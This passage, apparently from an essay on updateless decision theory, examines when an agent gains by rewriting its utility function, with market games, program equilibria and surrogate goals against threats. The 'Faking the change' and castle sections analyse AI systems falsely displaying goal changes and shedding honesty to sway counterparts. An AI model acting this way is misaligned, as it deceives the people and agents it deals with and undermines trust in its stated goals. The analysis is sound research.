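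This agent would gain by modifying itself. Suppose that on the first try it can press green and, with the same act, force its later self to press green. With r = 0.9, it values an ordinary green press at $1, a red press at $4.50, and the self-modifying press at $10. The modification would in effect make it more like UDT 1.1.

The failure depends on the agent being able to tell the two tries apart. If the experimenter didn't say which try it was, the agent would make both presses in response to the same observation. It would know that one decision settles both, and would choose green. According to *UDT1.01: The Story So Far*, when the observations differ, UDT 1.0 acts like a player independent of its alternate selves instead of teaming up with them.

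An agent can also run into trouble without being pessimistic. In the example that led Dai to UDT 1.1, two copies of an agent, numbered 1 and 2, each choose A or B, and they win only if they choose differently. A copy that thinks the other is equally likely to choose either letter has no reason to favor one. If both copies break the tie in the same way, they lose. The policy "A if I am number 1, B if I am number 2" wins every time, but a UDT 1.0 agent never considers the two responses together.

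### When UDT 1.0 can trust itself

Demski and colleagues prove two tiling theorems for UDT 1.0, and both need assumptions to exclude problems like these. Theorem 2 assumes *Policy Coordination* in addition to Policy Fairness. Policy Coordination requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each single action in it must also look at least as good to the agent as the action it actually takes. The pessimistic button-presser violates this because pressing green twice is better than pressing red twice, but when r is above 2/3, each green press looks worse to the agent than a red one.

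The proof is by contradiction. Suppose UDT 1.0 strictly prefers some self-modifying action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective policy is as good as the agent's actual policy. Policy Coordination then implies that the effective policy's response at that point looks at least as good as the self-modifying action. But that response isn't self-modifying, which contradicts the assumed strict preference.

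Demski and colleagues say the theorem is valid but disappointing. The agent trusts its later choices because the theorem rests on what they call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because the agent understands how it will make those choices.

Theorem 3 reaches the same conclusion, that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers no self-modifying action, while requiring the agent to reason about its own decision procedure. It needs five assumptions:

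- *Limited Self-Modification*: each self-modifying action changes the response to exactly one observation, which must be a different observation from the present one. It can't force a further self-modification.
- *Fine-Grained Fairness*: a self-modifying action is worth the same as its look-alike would be if the policy already contained the response that the modification forces.
- *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*: the agent is certain that it will respond to each observation with whatever action UDT 1.0 selects there. It need not know which action that is.
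- *Action Coordination*: the agent is certain that the response that looks best on its own at the other observation also belongs to the best pair of responses, where the response to the present observation is not self-modifying.
- *Faith in Joint Argmax*: if all the agent knows about the other response is that it belongs to the best pair, it must still expect at least as much utility as it would if it knew exactly what the best pair was. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that gives the highest value.)

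In the button game, pressing green while forcing the other press to be green is worth $10, the same as pressing green when the other press would be green anyway (Fine-Grained Fairness). No pair of presses is worth more than $10. If the agent presses green now and knows only that its other press will be the one from the best pair, it must still expect $10 (Faith in Joint Argmax). The press from the best pair is also the one that looks best on its own (Action Coordination), and the agent knows it will make whichever press looks best on its own (Knowledge of Decision Procedure). So it expects $10 from pressing green without modifying itself, and modifying itself can't improve on that.

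Faith in Joint Argmax is the hardest of the five to accept. Suppose the agent thinks there is only a 0.3 probability that it presses red on the other try. It presses green both times and wins the full $10. But on the first try it values an ordinary green press at only $7, because it knows that its later self will press whatever looks best and it isn't sure that this will be green. A press that also forces the other one to be green is worth $10 to it, so it would pay up to $3 for a modification it doesn't need. This temptation disappears completely only if the agent is certain that its later self will do as well as possible.

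Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. In keeping with the Vingean Principle, the agent need not predict the action itself, but its estimate of the action's value must be as good as if it could. They call this almost a violation of the principle. The assumption is also one-sided, so an agent that overestimates the value of its later choices satisfies it too. Overconfidence would then keep the agent from rewriting itself.

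An earlier version of the theorem, included in an appendix, has a simpler assumption about trusting later choices but a stricter one about coordination. The stricter assumption is that the agent is certain that learning one of its responses would never change which other response is best. No agent in the button game could meet that condition, because learning the color of one press makes it best for the other press to match. The main version allows the game, provided that green looks best to the agent from the start.

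An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience: Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, considers an agent whose faith in its later choices falls slightly short. If the shortfall is at most ε and the other assumptions hold exactly, the agent prefers any self-modification by at most ε. The button-presser with a 30% doubt fits this bound, since its shortfall and its preference for modifying itself are both $3. The manuscript then argues that an agent facing the same decision repeatedly can learn how well it chooses, so that its average shortfall shrinks toward zero. This requires extra conditions, such as trying every combination of responses many times. The result may suit an agent with a long series of similar decisions, but it offers little to one considering a permanent change of goals, which it can make only once.

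The Limited Self-Modification restriction makes Theorem 3 less useful for changes to utility functions. Adding a revenge term in the deterrence game may change only the agent's response to a raid, in which case the theorem can cover it. But an agent that stops caring about dollars and starts caring about stamps will act differently in almost every situation. Demski and colleagues expect that others could weaken the restriction considerably, but they doubt it will disappear for agents that learn. An agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The case against sweeping changes of goals therefore still depends mainly on Theorem 1, which requires an agent that can compare whole policies.

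### A theory of commitment or of rational choice?

Someone could accept all of this and still deny that it shows anything about rational choice. Elias Schmied argues this in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (LessWrong is the online forum where much of updateless decision theory developed). Schmied proposes making a single commitment to always do whatever it would have been good to have committed to doing. Someone who does this will behave like an updateless agent, whether or not they believe that each act is rational when the time comes. On this view, decision theory studies which choices are rational, and updatelessness belongs to a separate subject, which studies how to bind one's future self to choices that won't be rational when the time comes.

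If Schmied is right, the dominance argument is still sound but much less impressive. An agent that has already made every worthwhile commitment has nothing to gain from another one, and a rewritten utility function is just another commitment. The argument would not then show that retaliating after a raid is rational.

The difference is clearest in a scenario devised by the philosopher Will MacAskill. In Schmied's version, an agent must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box will cover the agent's home in glitter, which takes hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will kill the agent if it takes that box. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected the agent, on seeing a bomb, to take the right-hand box. Had it expected the agent to take the left-hand box, it would have left that box empty. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases.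 Under the prior, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a tiny risk of death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost guarantees hours of cleaning. Unless death is more than about a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, an updateless agent takes the left-hand box even after seeing the bomb, and it sees no benefit in rewriting itself at the last moment to avoid doing so.

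Many people find this absurd, and Schmied's framing lets them call the choice irrational while agreeing that it would have been good to commit to it. Dai objected to the framing in a comment on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory*. He thinks rationality is a core part of what we should do, and that it makes no sense to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational before ruling out a more elegant account, in which we always do what is rational. Schmied answered that he meant the framing mainly as a way to start a conversation, and that one could just as well say rationality has two facets. Dai replied that he would not give up conceptual clarity to persuade people more easily unless the compromise would be easy to undo. Schmied himself doesn't think the framing ultimately works. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full theory needs metaphysical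 claims, which he defends.

The commitment reading doesn't fully describe even how updateless agents behave. If an updating agent makes the blanket commitment only after seeing Omega's coin land heads, it has no reason to commit to paying Omega. An updateless agent pays anyway, because it does what would have been best to commit to under its prior, even if it never had a chance to commit.

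## What if others respond to the agent's preferences and not to its policy?

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an intelligent system will often gain by changing its goals, then pose a riddle that seems to refute this claim. Let π be the best behavior under the system's present utility function U, and let π′ be the best behavior under a new function U′. If the change is worth making, π′ must do better than π under U, which contradicts the definition of π. And if π′ really is better, the system could keep U and switch to π′.

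They answer that π′ may itself include changing U. They imagine a villain with a gun and a neuroscanner that shows him the system's utility function. Unless the system changes its function to U′, he will shoot it and then destroy everything that has high value under U. He would shoot even a system that kept U but imitated a U′-maximiser perfectly.

Like the dominance argument, the riddle assumes that adopting a new utility function is worth exactly as much as behaving the same way under the old one. Policy Fairness guarantees this, but it isn't true in the neuroscanner case. The published reviews of *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* show that the riddle came from a referee. After reading the authors' answer, the referee agreed that the neuroscanner case seemed to work but doubted that it supported any general claim.

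Miller and colleagues list three conditions that account for most cases in which a system would want to rewrite its function:

- It expects to do better by its old function if it makes the change.
- It cares how other agents will interact with it.
- Other agents can observe its utility function, at least in part.

The first condition is necessary and sufficient, but it usually holds only if the other two do. The deterrence game can meet all three for an updating agent. An updateless agent gains nothing from adding a revenge term in that game, because the attacker predicts what it would do. It gains from a rewrite only if its *counterpart*, the agent whose treatment of it is at stake, responds to the utility function itself and not just to the policy.

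The villain is an awkward example of such a counterpart because he might not bother to threaten an agent that would refuse. An ordinary market shows the same effect without a threat.

### Two firms and a visible goal

Two firms make the same product, and each decides how much to make without seeing the other's decision. The more they make in total, the lower the price. Suppose the margin on each unit, its price minus its cost, is 12 minus total output. A firm that cares only about profit and expects its rival to make q units does best by making (12 − q)/2 units. If both firms care only about profit, each makes 4 units at a margin of 4 and earns 16.

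Now suppose firm 1 visibly rewrites its utility function, so that its later self values each unit at 3 more than the profit it brings. The later self takes the rival's output q as given and produces (15 − q)/2. The rival sees the new goal and works out what follows from it. The only outputs consistent with both firms' rules are 6 for firm 1 and 3 for the rival. The margin is now 3, so firm 1 earns 18 in real profit, excluding the bonus, and the rival earns 9.

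Firm 1 does best with a bonus of 3. For a bonus s of up to 12, its real profit is 16 + 4s/3 − 2s²/9, which peaks at s = 3 and falls below 16, its profit with no bonus, once s exceeds 6.

An updateless firm doesn't need the bonus if the rival predicts its output. The policy "make 6 units" leads the rival to make 3, and firm 1 earns 18 without changing its goals. But suppose the rival responds only to firm 1's goals. Seeing that firm 1 cares only about profit, the rival expects it to make 4 units and makes 4 itself. If firm 1 then makes 6, the margin drops to 2 and it earns 12. The same output would earn 18 with the rewrite, so Policy Fairness fails.

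Firm 1 can earn at most 16 against this rival if it keeps its goals, by making 4 units. With the rewrite it earns 18. A policy with a rewrite is therefore strictly better than every policy without one, judged by the original utility function and prior, so an updateless agent in this position needs to rewrite its utility function.

The rival's expectations come true even though it ignores how firm 1 makes decisions. If firm 1 knows the rival will make 4 units no matter what, it can do no better than to make 4 itself, which is what the rival expected. Experience would therefore give the rival no reason to change its method.

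### Faking the change

If the rival sees only the goals that firm 1 displays, firm 1 can earn even more by faking the bonus. The rival makes 3 units, as before, but firm 1 still cares only about profit and makes its best reply of 4.5 units. It earns 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25.

| What the rival responds to | Firm 1 keeps its goals | Firm 1 really adds the bonus of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's predicted output | 18 | 18 |
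| Firm 1's real goals | 16 | 18 |
| A display of the bonus, real or fake | 20.25 | 18 |

Miller and colleagues draw the same conclusion about their AI systems, which would always prefer to convince others falsely that they had changed. If its rival believed every display, firm 1 could feign a bonus of 12, which would imply an output of 12 and leave the rival no profitable sales. The rival would close down, and firm 1 would make 6 units and earn 36, a monopolist's profit. A sensible rival therefore discounts displays that cost nothing to fake.

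Suppose the fake bonus of 3 convinces the rival with probability d, and firm 1 learns whether it worked before choosing its output. Firm 1's expected profit from the fake is 16 + 4.25d, because an unconvinced rival makes its usual 4 units. If the rival always recognises a real rewrite, the fake earns more on average than the rewrite when d is above about 0.47. This assumes that a firm caught faking faces no penalty.

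The possibility of faking a change to the utility function also helps show where Theorem 1 applies. Policy Fairness is a natural assumption when the counterpart sees only the agent's behavior, because the counterpart responds the same way to a real change and to the faked one that Demski and colleagues pair with it. The assumption becomes doubtful when the counterpart can see inside the agent.

Miller and colleagues suggest several ways this could happen. An AI system could show its code to others, or rewrite the code to make its goals easier to read. A group of systems could submit their code to a program that reveals their utility functions and nothing else. Even without showing its code, a system reveals some of its goals through its choices, and to hide them it would have to make some choices against its own interests.

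The referee who raised the riddle also pointed out that if a system can edit its utility function, reading the function today may not reveal how the system will act tomorrow. So a counterpart needs evidence that the new goals are real and that they will last. In the output game, the rival has to believe that the bonus will still be there when firm 1 sets its output.

The rewrite can also backfire if the later self is updateless. The 18 in the table's top right cell assumes that the later self takes the rival's output as given. An updateless later self that knows the rival predicts its output has a further reason to expand. Its best policy under the new utility function is to make 9 units, to which the rival replies with 1.5, and Firm 1's real profit is then only 13.5. This can happen because the rewrite adds a second commitment to the one the agent could already make by being updateless.

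### When both sides rewrite

The rival can give itself a bonus too. If firm 1 has a bonus of s, the rival's best bonus is 3 − s/4. When both firms choose their bonuses at the same time, each chooses 2.4. Each then makes 4.8 units at a margin of 2.4 and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither had rewritten its utility function.

Both firms would gain if they both rewrote their utility functions in the opposite direction. If each firm visibly valued every unit at 3 less than the profit on it, each would make 3 units and earn 18. But if the rival did this, firm 1 would do best by giving itself a bonus of 3.75 per unit, so neither firm has a reason to cut back alone.

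Miller and colleagues describe an extreme version of this contest, in which many AI systems compete for barely enough resources to survive. The systems meet in pairs each day, and a system can arrange cooperation only by showing, in its utility function, that it is willing to cooperate. The more weight a system gives to influencing others, the more resources it gets. Systems that give influence slightly less weight than their neighbours do die out, so the survivors end up giving it nearly all their weight and almost none to what they first cared about.

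One referee warned that the first version of this argument seemed to defeat itself, although the referee didn't think it really did. If the systems all converge on the same utility function, they should coordinate better, and could then agree to stop the race. The published paper accepts that converging on shared aims would help them cooperate, and adds that rival aims such as individual survival would hinder cooperation. It also allows for coalitions that average their members' goals. If a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser each adopt half of the other's goal, each gives up half of its original aim, but the pair still cares about both.

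### Owners and managers

Economists have studied a version of the output game in which an owner and a manager replace each firm that rewrites itself. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) describes owners who want only profit but leave decisions about output to their managers. Each owner first chooses how to pay the manager. The managers then learn each other's contracts and the state of the market, and choose how much to make. The owner corresponds to the agent before a rewrite, and the manager to the agent after it.

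The manager's pay depends on α × profit + (1 − α) × sales revenue. With α = 1 the manager maximises profit, and with a lower α the manager also values sales revenue. Fershtman and Judd show that when firms compete by choosing quantities, each owner sets α below 1, because an aggressive manager leads the other firm's manager to produce less.

Their formulas match the output game. Suppose a unit costs 12 to make and sells for 24 minus total output. Each owner then sets α at 0.8. A manager paid this way treats the cost of a unit as 0.8 × 12 = 9.6, which has the same effect as placing an extra value of 2.4 on each unit. Each firm earns 11.52.

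Owners can sometimes get this effect without changing their managers' goals. Fershtman and Judd also consider contracts that force the manager to make a fixed quantity. If owners know demand in advance, a fixed quantity gets an owner the same result as a sales incentive, provided the rival will respond. In the output game, a visible order to make 6 units works as well as a bonus of 3. If both owners can give fixed orders, 4 units each is also an equilibrium, because a manager with a fixed order can't respond to the other manager's incentives.

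Fixed orders work badly when demand is uncertain, because the owner wants the manager to respond to actual market conditions. Fershtman and Judd therefore think uncertainty makes their incentive contracts more plausible. An updateless firm has less need for this flexibility, because its policy can specify a different output for each state of the market, but it has difficulty getting the rival to respond to that policy.

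The best change of goals also depends on the kind of competition. If the firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners set α above 1 to make their managers less eager for sales, because when one firm raises its price, the other has reason to do so too. Suppose each firm sells 12 − 2 × its own price + the rival's price, and has no costs. Two ordinary profit maximisers charge 4 and earn 32 each. If each can visibly reduce the value it puts on each unit sold, each chooses a reduction of about 0.55, charges about 4.36 and earns about 33.3, so both gain from the rewrites. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, found the same contrast, with quantity competition moving closer to perfect competition and price competition closer to collusion.

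A monopolist has no reason to distort its manager's goals, because it has no rival that would react to them. The effect also fades as the number of firms grows, because each firm's own choice comes to matter very little.

### Tastes that evolve

The benefit of visible goals extends well beyond these markets. In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) consider players whose preferences differ from their actual payoffs because they are, for example, altruistic, spiteful or overconfident. They prove that in almost every game, and for almost every family of such distortions, some degree of the distortion benefits the player. The distortion may have to point in a particular direction, since a little spite will usually hurt a player whom a little altruism would help.

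A small distortion of an agent's preferences can help it because the direct loss is smaller than the gain from the other agent's response. In the output game, a bonus of 0.3 per unit leads firm 1 to make 4.2 units instead of 4. If the rival still made 4, firm 1 would lose only 0.04, because small changes near the best output barely affect profit. But the rival sees the bonus and cuts its own output by 0.1, which gains firm 1 0.42. Firm 1's profit rises from 16 to 16.38.

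Heifetz and colleagues use the result to explain how preferences might evolve. If people with higher payoffs have more children or attract more imitators, the population won't settle on people who maximise their payoffs. It also implies that in almost any game a player can gain by hiring a delegate with different preferences. The theorem applies to games with a continuous range of actions, such as outputs and prices, and the main results assume that players observe each other's preferences perfectly.

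The theorem compares players with distorted preferences to players who maximise their actual payoffs, taking the other's action as given. It doesn't cover a firm whose policy is to make 6 units and whose rival foresees this. So it doesn't show that an updateless agent would gain from a distortion in almost every game. The result carries over only if the rival responds only to preferences, because an updateless agent then can't influence the rival through its policy.

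Hidden preferences don't give this advantage. If firm 1 adds its bonus of 3 in secret, the rival makes 4 units, firm 1's later self makes 5.5, and firm 1 earns 13.75 instead of 16. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) studied the evolution of preferences in a very general model and confirmed earlier findings that when nobody can observe preferences, stable populations behave as if they were maximising their actual payoffs.

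Most real cases fall somewhere in between, and the way information is limited matters. Pardo (2017) reports in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that Dekel and his coauthors found some otherwise stable outcomes can become unstable if players occasionally see a signal that fully reveals the other's preferences, however rare the signal is. But Pardo shows that if each signal is almost uninformative, an equilibrium in which any change of action makes a player strictly worse off remains stable no matter how often the signals arrive.

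Suppose that in the output game the rival sees firm 1's real goals with some probability and otherwise assumes that it has ordinary ones. If the probability is one half, the best rewrite raises firm 1's expected profit from 16 to about 16.33. If it is one in ten, the gain is only about 0.01. Even a small chance of being seen therefore makes some rewrite worthwhile, provided that rewriting costs almost nothing.

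### Reading behavior, code or goals

Game theorists have also studied counterparts that read source code. In *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), the players submit computer programs to act for them, and each program can read the others' code. Oesterheld (2018) explains in *Robust program equilibrium* that Tennenholtz's solution for the prisoner's dilemma is a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting something else.

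The two firms could use the same idea to avoid their contest. Each submits the program "make 3 units if the rival's program is identical to this one, and otherwise make 4". Each then makes 3 units and earns 18. If one firm submits a different program, its rival makes 4 units, and the firm can earn at most 16.

But exact matching treats programs differently even if they behave identically. An extra space in the code could end the cooperation. An updateless firm that already had the right policy, but had coded it differently, would have to replace its own code to get the 18. That would break Policy Fairness even though the firm's goals wouldn't change.

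Other programs can cooperate even if their code differs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) use mathematical logic to build programs that check what can be proved about each other's behavior. Oesterheld's program instead cooperates immediately with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how its opponent would act against it and does the same. The small chance of cooperating immediately stops two such programs from simulating each other forever.

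*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies programs that simulate their opponents. These programs treat two opponents alike if the opponents act alike, which is close to what Policy Fairness requires. However, they can't always support every outcome that text-matching programs can. The paper shows that they need a shared source of randomness to match Tennenholtz's general result.

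How a counterpart treats an agent therefore depends on how it uses the agent's code. If it uses the code to predict behavior, an updateless agent can keep its goals. If it compares the text, the agent may have to change its code but perhaps not its goals. If it looks only at the utility function, the agent can benefit from changing its goals.

A counterpart that responds only to an agent's goals can also give the agent a reason to remove a good trait, such as honesty. Miller and colleagues describe an AI system defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong leaves it alone, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the surrounding fields. Suppose these outcomes are worth 10, 0 and 7 to the defender. If everyone knows that the defender is willing to lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and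 raids the fields, so the defender gets 7. If the defender's visible goals rule out lying, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever that is true. The attacker can then infer from silence that the castle is weak, so the defender averages only 5.

An honest updateless defender can adopt a policy that Miller and colleagues don't discuss, which is to say nothing whether the castle is strong or weak. An attacker who predicts this policy learns nothing from the silence and raids the fields, so the defender gets its 7 without lying or changing its goals. But an attacker who sees only that the defender dislikes lying will expect a strong defender to speak up, and will take silence as a sign of weakness. Against that attacker, the defender gains 2 by visibly giving up its dislike of lying.

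In other settings, a system faces pressure to edit its goals. Once people know that it could make itself honest this way, they may take its failure to do so as a sign that it plans to deceive them. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that would visibly compel someone to tell the truth on a first date or in a criminal trial. Anyone who declined to cast it would look more suspicious than if the spell didn't exist.

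The system also cannot rely on reputation alone. An agent that breaks a promise usually loses trust in later dealings, which gives it a reason to keep its word. But a system that can visibly edit its goals could break a promise and then win back trust by adding a strong dislike of breaking promises. It therefore has less to lose by breaking a promise, so others have less reason to trust it even if it has a good reputation.

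### Is it fair to respond to goals?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) offers a way to dismiss these cases. Demski and colleagues take their idea of a fair problem from this work, in which Yudkowsky calls the particular way an agent thinks its "ritual of cognition". If an agent's goals are part of that ritual, problems in which others respond to those goals are unfair and can't be used to test a decision theory. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar restriction in their later work on functional decision theory, a close relative of updateless decision theory.

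Some restriction of this kind is reasonable, because for any decision theory, we can invent a being that pays a million dollars to everyone who doesn't use it. Followers of that theory will do worse than others, but this doesn't show that they reason badly. We can likewise invent a being that pays any agent to give up its present utility function. Both updating and updateless agents would have reason to accept if the payment was large enough by their old function, so an updateless agent's acceptance isn't evidence of a weakness in updatelessness.

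However, it is harder to say why responding to goals should count as unfair. If it is fair to punish agents for walking east because they could walk another way, then it would also be fair to treat an agent according to its goals if it can edit its utility function. By the same reasoning, it would be fair to treat an agent according to its programming language if it could translate its code from C++ into Python. So the ability to do otherwise can't be what separates fair problems from unfair ones when agents can modify themselves.

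A defender could instead say that goals are fair grounds for reward or punishment only so far as they affect what the agent does. That gives the right answer for the arbitrary being with a million dollars. But it also excludes the rival in the output game, which isn't punishing anyone. The rival is trying to maximize its profit, and it uses firm 1's goals because they are the best evidence it has.

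Wherever defenders of updateless decision theory draw the line between fair and unfair problems, when they call a problem unfair they concede that an agent facing it would gain by rewriting itself. Their reason for not judging the theory by that problem doesn't help the agent decide what to do.

Others would reply that such cases are too common to exclude. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) notes that agents can increasingly see each other's internal workings. Companies can read each other's bylaws, and software systems can read each other's source code. Bylaws and pay contracts often reveal what an organisation is trying to achieve more clearly than what it will do in a particular situation. In Fershtman and Judd's model, for example, managers know each other's incentives and must infer each other's output from them.

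On this view, an updateless agent that rewrites its goals is not paradoxical, because the rewrite is an action that a policy can include, like signing a contract. The decision theory works as intended when the agent picks such a policy, but it no longer supports the claim that an updateless agent never needs a new utility function.

The benefit of rewriting in these cases comes entirely from how others respond, so it shrinks as they get better at predicting behavior. Suppose the rival predicts firm 1's output with probability h and otherwise looks only at firm 1's goals. With a rewrite that leads it to make 6 units, firm 1 earns 18 whatever h is. Without a rewrite, it can earn 16 when h is 0, about 16.33 when h is 0.5, and about 17.47 when h is 0.9. The advantage of rewriting falls from 2 to about 0.53 as h rises from 0 to 0.9, and disappears only when the rival always predicts the output.

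Another referee of Miller and colleagues' paper argued that updateless decision theory can handle at least some of their cases without self-modification. The referee added that agents who recognised this would probably rather become updateless than change their utility functions, which could undermine the paper's whole argument. Miller and colleagues chose not to discuss updateless decision theory in their revision.

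In the output game, the referee is right if the rival can recognise an updateless firm and work out its policy. The updateless firm then earns 18 and still cares only about profit, so it has no bonus that could lead it to choose badly if the market later changes. But if the rival checks only what the firm values, an updating firm gains nothing by making itself updateless, because the rival sees the same goal as before and still makes 4 units.

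## Can a changed goal limit the harm from threats?

A threat is worth making only if the victim might give in. Suppose an extorter demands a payment of 20. If the agent refuses, the extorter inflicts harm worth 100 on it and loses 10 itself. If extorters know that the agent pays, it loses 20 to each of them. If they know that it refuses, they have nothing to gain and 10 to lose, so they leave it alone.

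An updating agent that faces a real threat gives in, because it would rather lose 20 than 100. An updateless agent refuses if refusing is the better policy under its prior, and it doesn't need a new goal to refuse. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI system could make itself a poor target by publicly changing its utility function to include a strong dislike of giving in to blackmail. Like the revenge term, this change doesn't benefit an updateless agent if extorters predict its policy.

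With either method, the agent needs to know what counts as blackmail. Miller and colleagues imagine two players who must agree how to split $100 or get nothing. A player who won't settle for less than $80 seems close to a blackmailer, but one who asks for $50 doesn't, and nor does a barista who won't hand over a latte until the customer pays. One possible test is whether the threatener would have any interest in the harmful act if it weren't making a threat. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes threats this way. By this test the barista isn't a blackmailer, but a player who would turn down $40 to hold out for an even split is. A sensible refusal policy therefore also needs some standard for what a fair demand is.

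Some extorters will threaten anyway. They may misjudge the agent, want a reputation among other victims, or have committed themselves before they learned whom they were dealing with. If the policy deters 90% of extorters and the other 10% go ahead, the expected loss from refusing is 0.1 × 100 = 10. This is better than paying 20 every time, but the agent still suffers the full harm in one case out of ten. If the harm were 300, the expected loss from refusing would be 30, so an updateless agent with this prior would pay.

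### A harmless target

A *surrogate goal* is meant to reduce the harm from threats that are carried out. The agent starts to care about something harmless, in the hope that extorters will threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently proposed something similar.

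Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a case in which Bob demands money from Alice and threatens to kill her if she refuses. Alice changes her utility function from U to U + V, where V gives great weight to preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If bargaining fails and he carries out this threat, Alice is still alive and has lost nothing according to U.

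Alice may still pay, since the sphere now horrifies her. Suppose she pays in three cases out of four and Bob carries out his threat in the fourth. With the earlier stakes, she loses an average of 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 when Bob threatens her original goal. If he threatens to make the sphere instead and she pays just as often, she loses only the 15 in payments. Bob gets 0.75 × 20 − 0.25 × 10 = 12.5 either way, provided he loses as much by making the sphere as he would by causing the original harm. The change of goal therefore leaves Alice 25 better off and Bob no worse off.

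An agent that refuses all threats can also use a surrogate goal. If the 10% of extorters who go ahead aim at the surrogate, the agent's expected loss falls from 10 to nearly 0. Baumann says agents can combine surrogate goals with any other defense. He suggests adopting the surrogate first, because extorters may punish an agent for committing to refuse, and the surrogate could deflect that punishment too.

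The goal needs careful design. Baumann chose such an odd object because it almost never occurs naturally, so Alice can ignore it when nobody is threatening her. She could also care about spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat, but she would then need a reliable way to recognise threats. The surrogate should be unrelated to what she already values. If it were "prevent murder", Bob could attack both goals by threatening to kill her. And if V depended on the size of the sphere, Bob could strengthen his threat by threatening to make a bigger one, without also threatening to kill her.

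### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a *Pareto improvement* if it leaves nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) generalises surrogate goals to changes that are Pareto improvements however the bargaining would have gone.

In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want an oil-rich desert. Each appoints a representative, who chooses whether to raise an army and whether to demand the desert. If only one country has an army, it gets 5 and the other gets −5, so both representatives will raise armies. If both then demand the desert, the countries go to war and each gets −3.

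The countries instead tell their representatives not to raise armies and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The table lists Aliceland's payoff first.

| Who demands the desert | With armies | Without armies, as representatives score it | Without armies, real payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
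| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that a clash now gives each country 1 instead of −3. If each representative makes a demand with probability 1/4, which is the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The new instructions are at least as good for both countries in every row, so the countries don't need to know this probability.

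Oesterheld and Conitzer call a changed game Γˢ a safe Pareto improvement on the original game Γ if

```
u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ))   with certainty
```

where Π is the outcome the representatives reach and u lists the original players' utilities. To show that this holds for the desert, they assume that removing options that are always worse doesn't change how representatives play, and that representatives play two games with the same structure in the same way. Each country must also make its instruction conditional on the other's. Otherwise one of them could send an army against an unarmed rival.

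Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of Oesterheld and Conitzer's examples, two robots share a resource and choose which of two projects to work on. One robot is tempted to steal the resource, so the other wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner could forbid stealing, but this alone would change the robot's incentives in choosing a project, perhaps to the other owner's disadvantage. So she also changes its utility function to keep those incentives as they were. This protects the other owner's bargaining position, so he has less reason to retaliate.

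### Does the goal have to change?

Baumann himself noted that an updateless agent doesn't need to modify itself to get the benefit of a surrogate goal. If the best policy according to U is to act like a U + V maximiser when someone threatens to make a sphere, the agent will do that.

An updating agent would find this harder. If Alice updates and still cares only about U, she refuses to pay when Bob threatens to make the sphere, because she knows it is harmless. Bob can predict this, so he threatens her life instead, and her average loss goes back to 40. She could solve this problem by really coming to hate the sphere. An updateless Alice can treat the sphere as seriously as a death threat while knowing that it is harmless, just as she can pay Omega after seeing heads.

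A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, calls such a policy *concession-equivalent*. Under such a policy, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal that would cost the threatener about as much to carry out. The agenda says this doesn't require the agent to change its preferences broadly.

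Oesterheld and colleagues built something close to a concession-equivalent policy out of language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading rumors about him, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of the company's own money. The best method overall had three steps. A model first checked whether the text contained a surrogate threat, and then rewrote any such threat as the ordinary one. A model with no information about surrogate goals then answered the rewritten text. If the first two steps work perfectly, the answers to the two threats must match, because the last model receives only an ordinary threat.

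Training a model further on suitable answers matched the original responses slightly better than the three-step method did, and telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much worse. But the training had more side effects. In scenarios where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the model's behavior by about 9%, compared with 1% to 5% for the three-step method. The experiment used models that are now old, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and involved no real threateners. So it supports the claim that a system can respond as if it had a surrogate goal, but it doesn't test whether extorters would switch targets.

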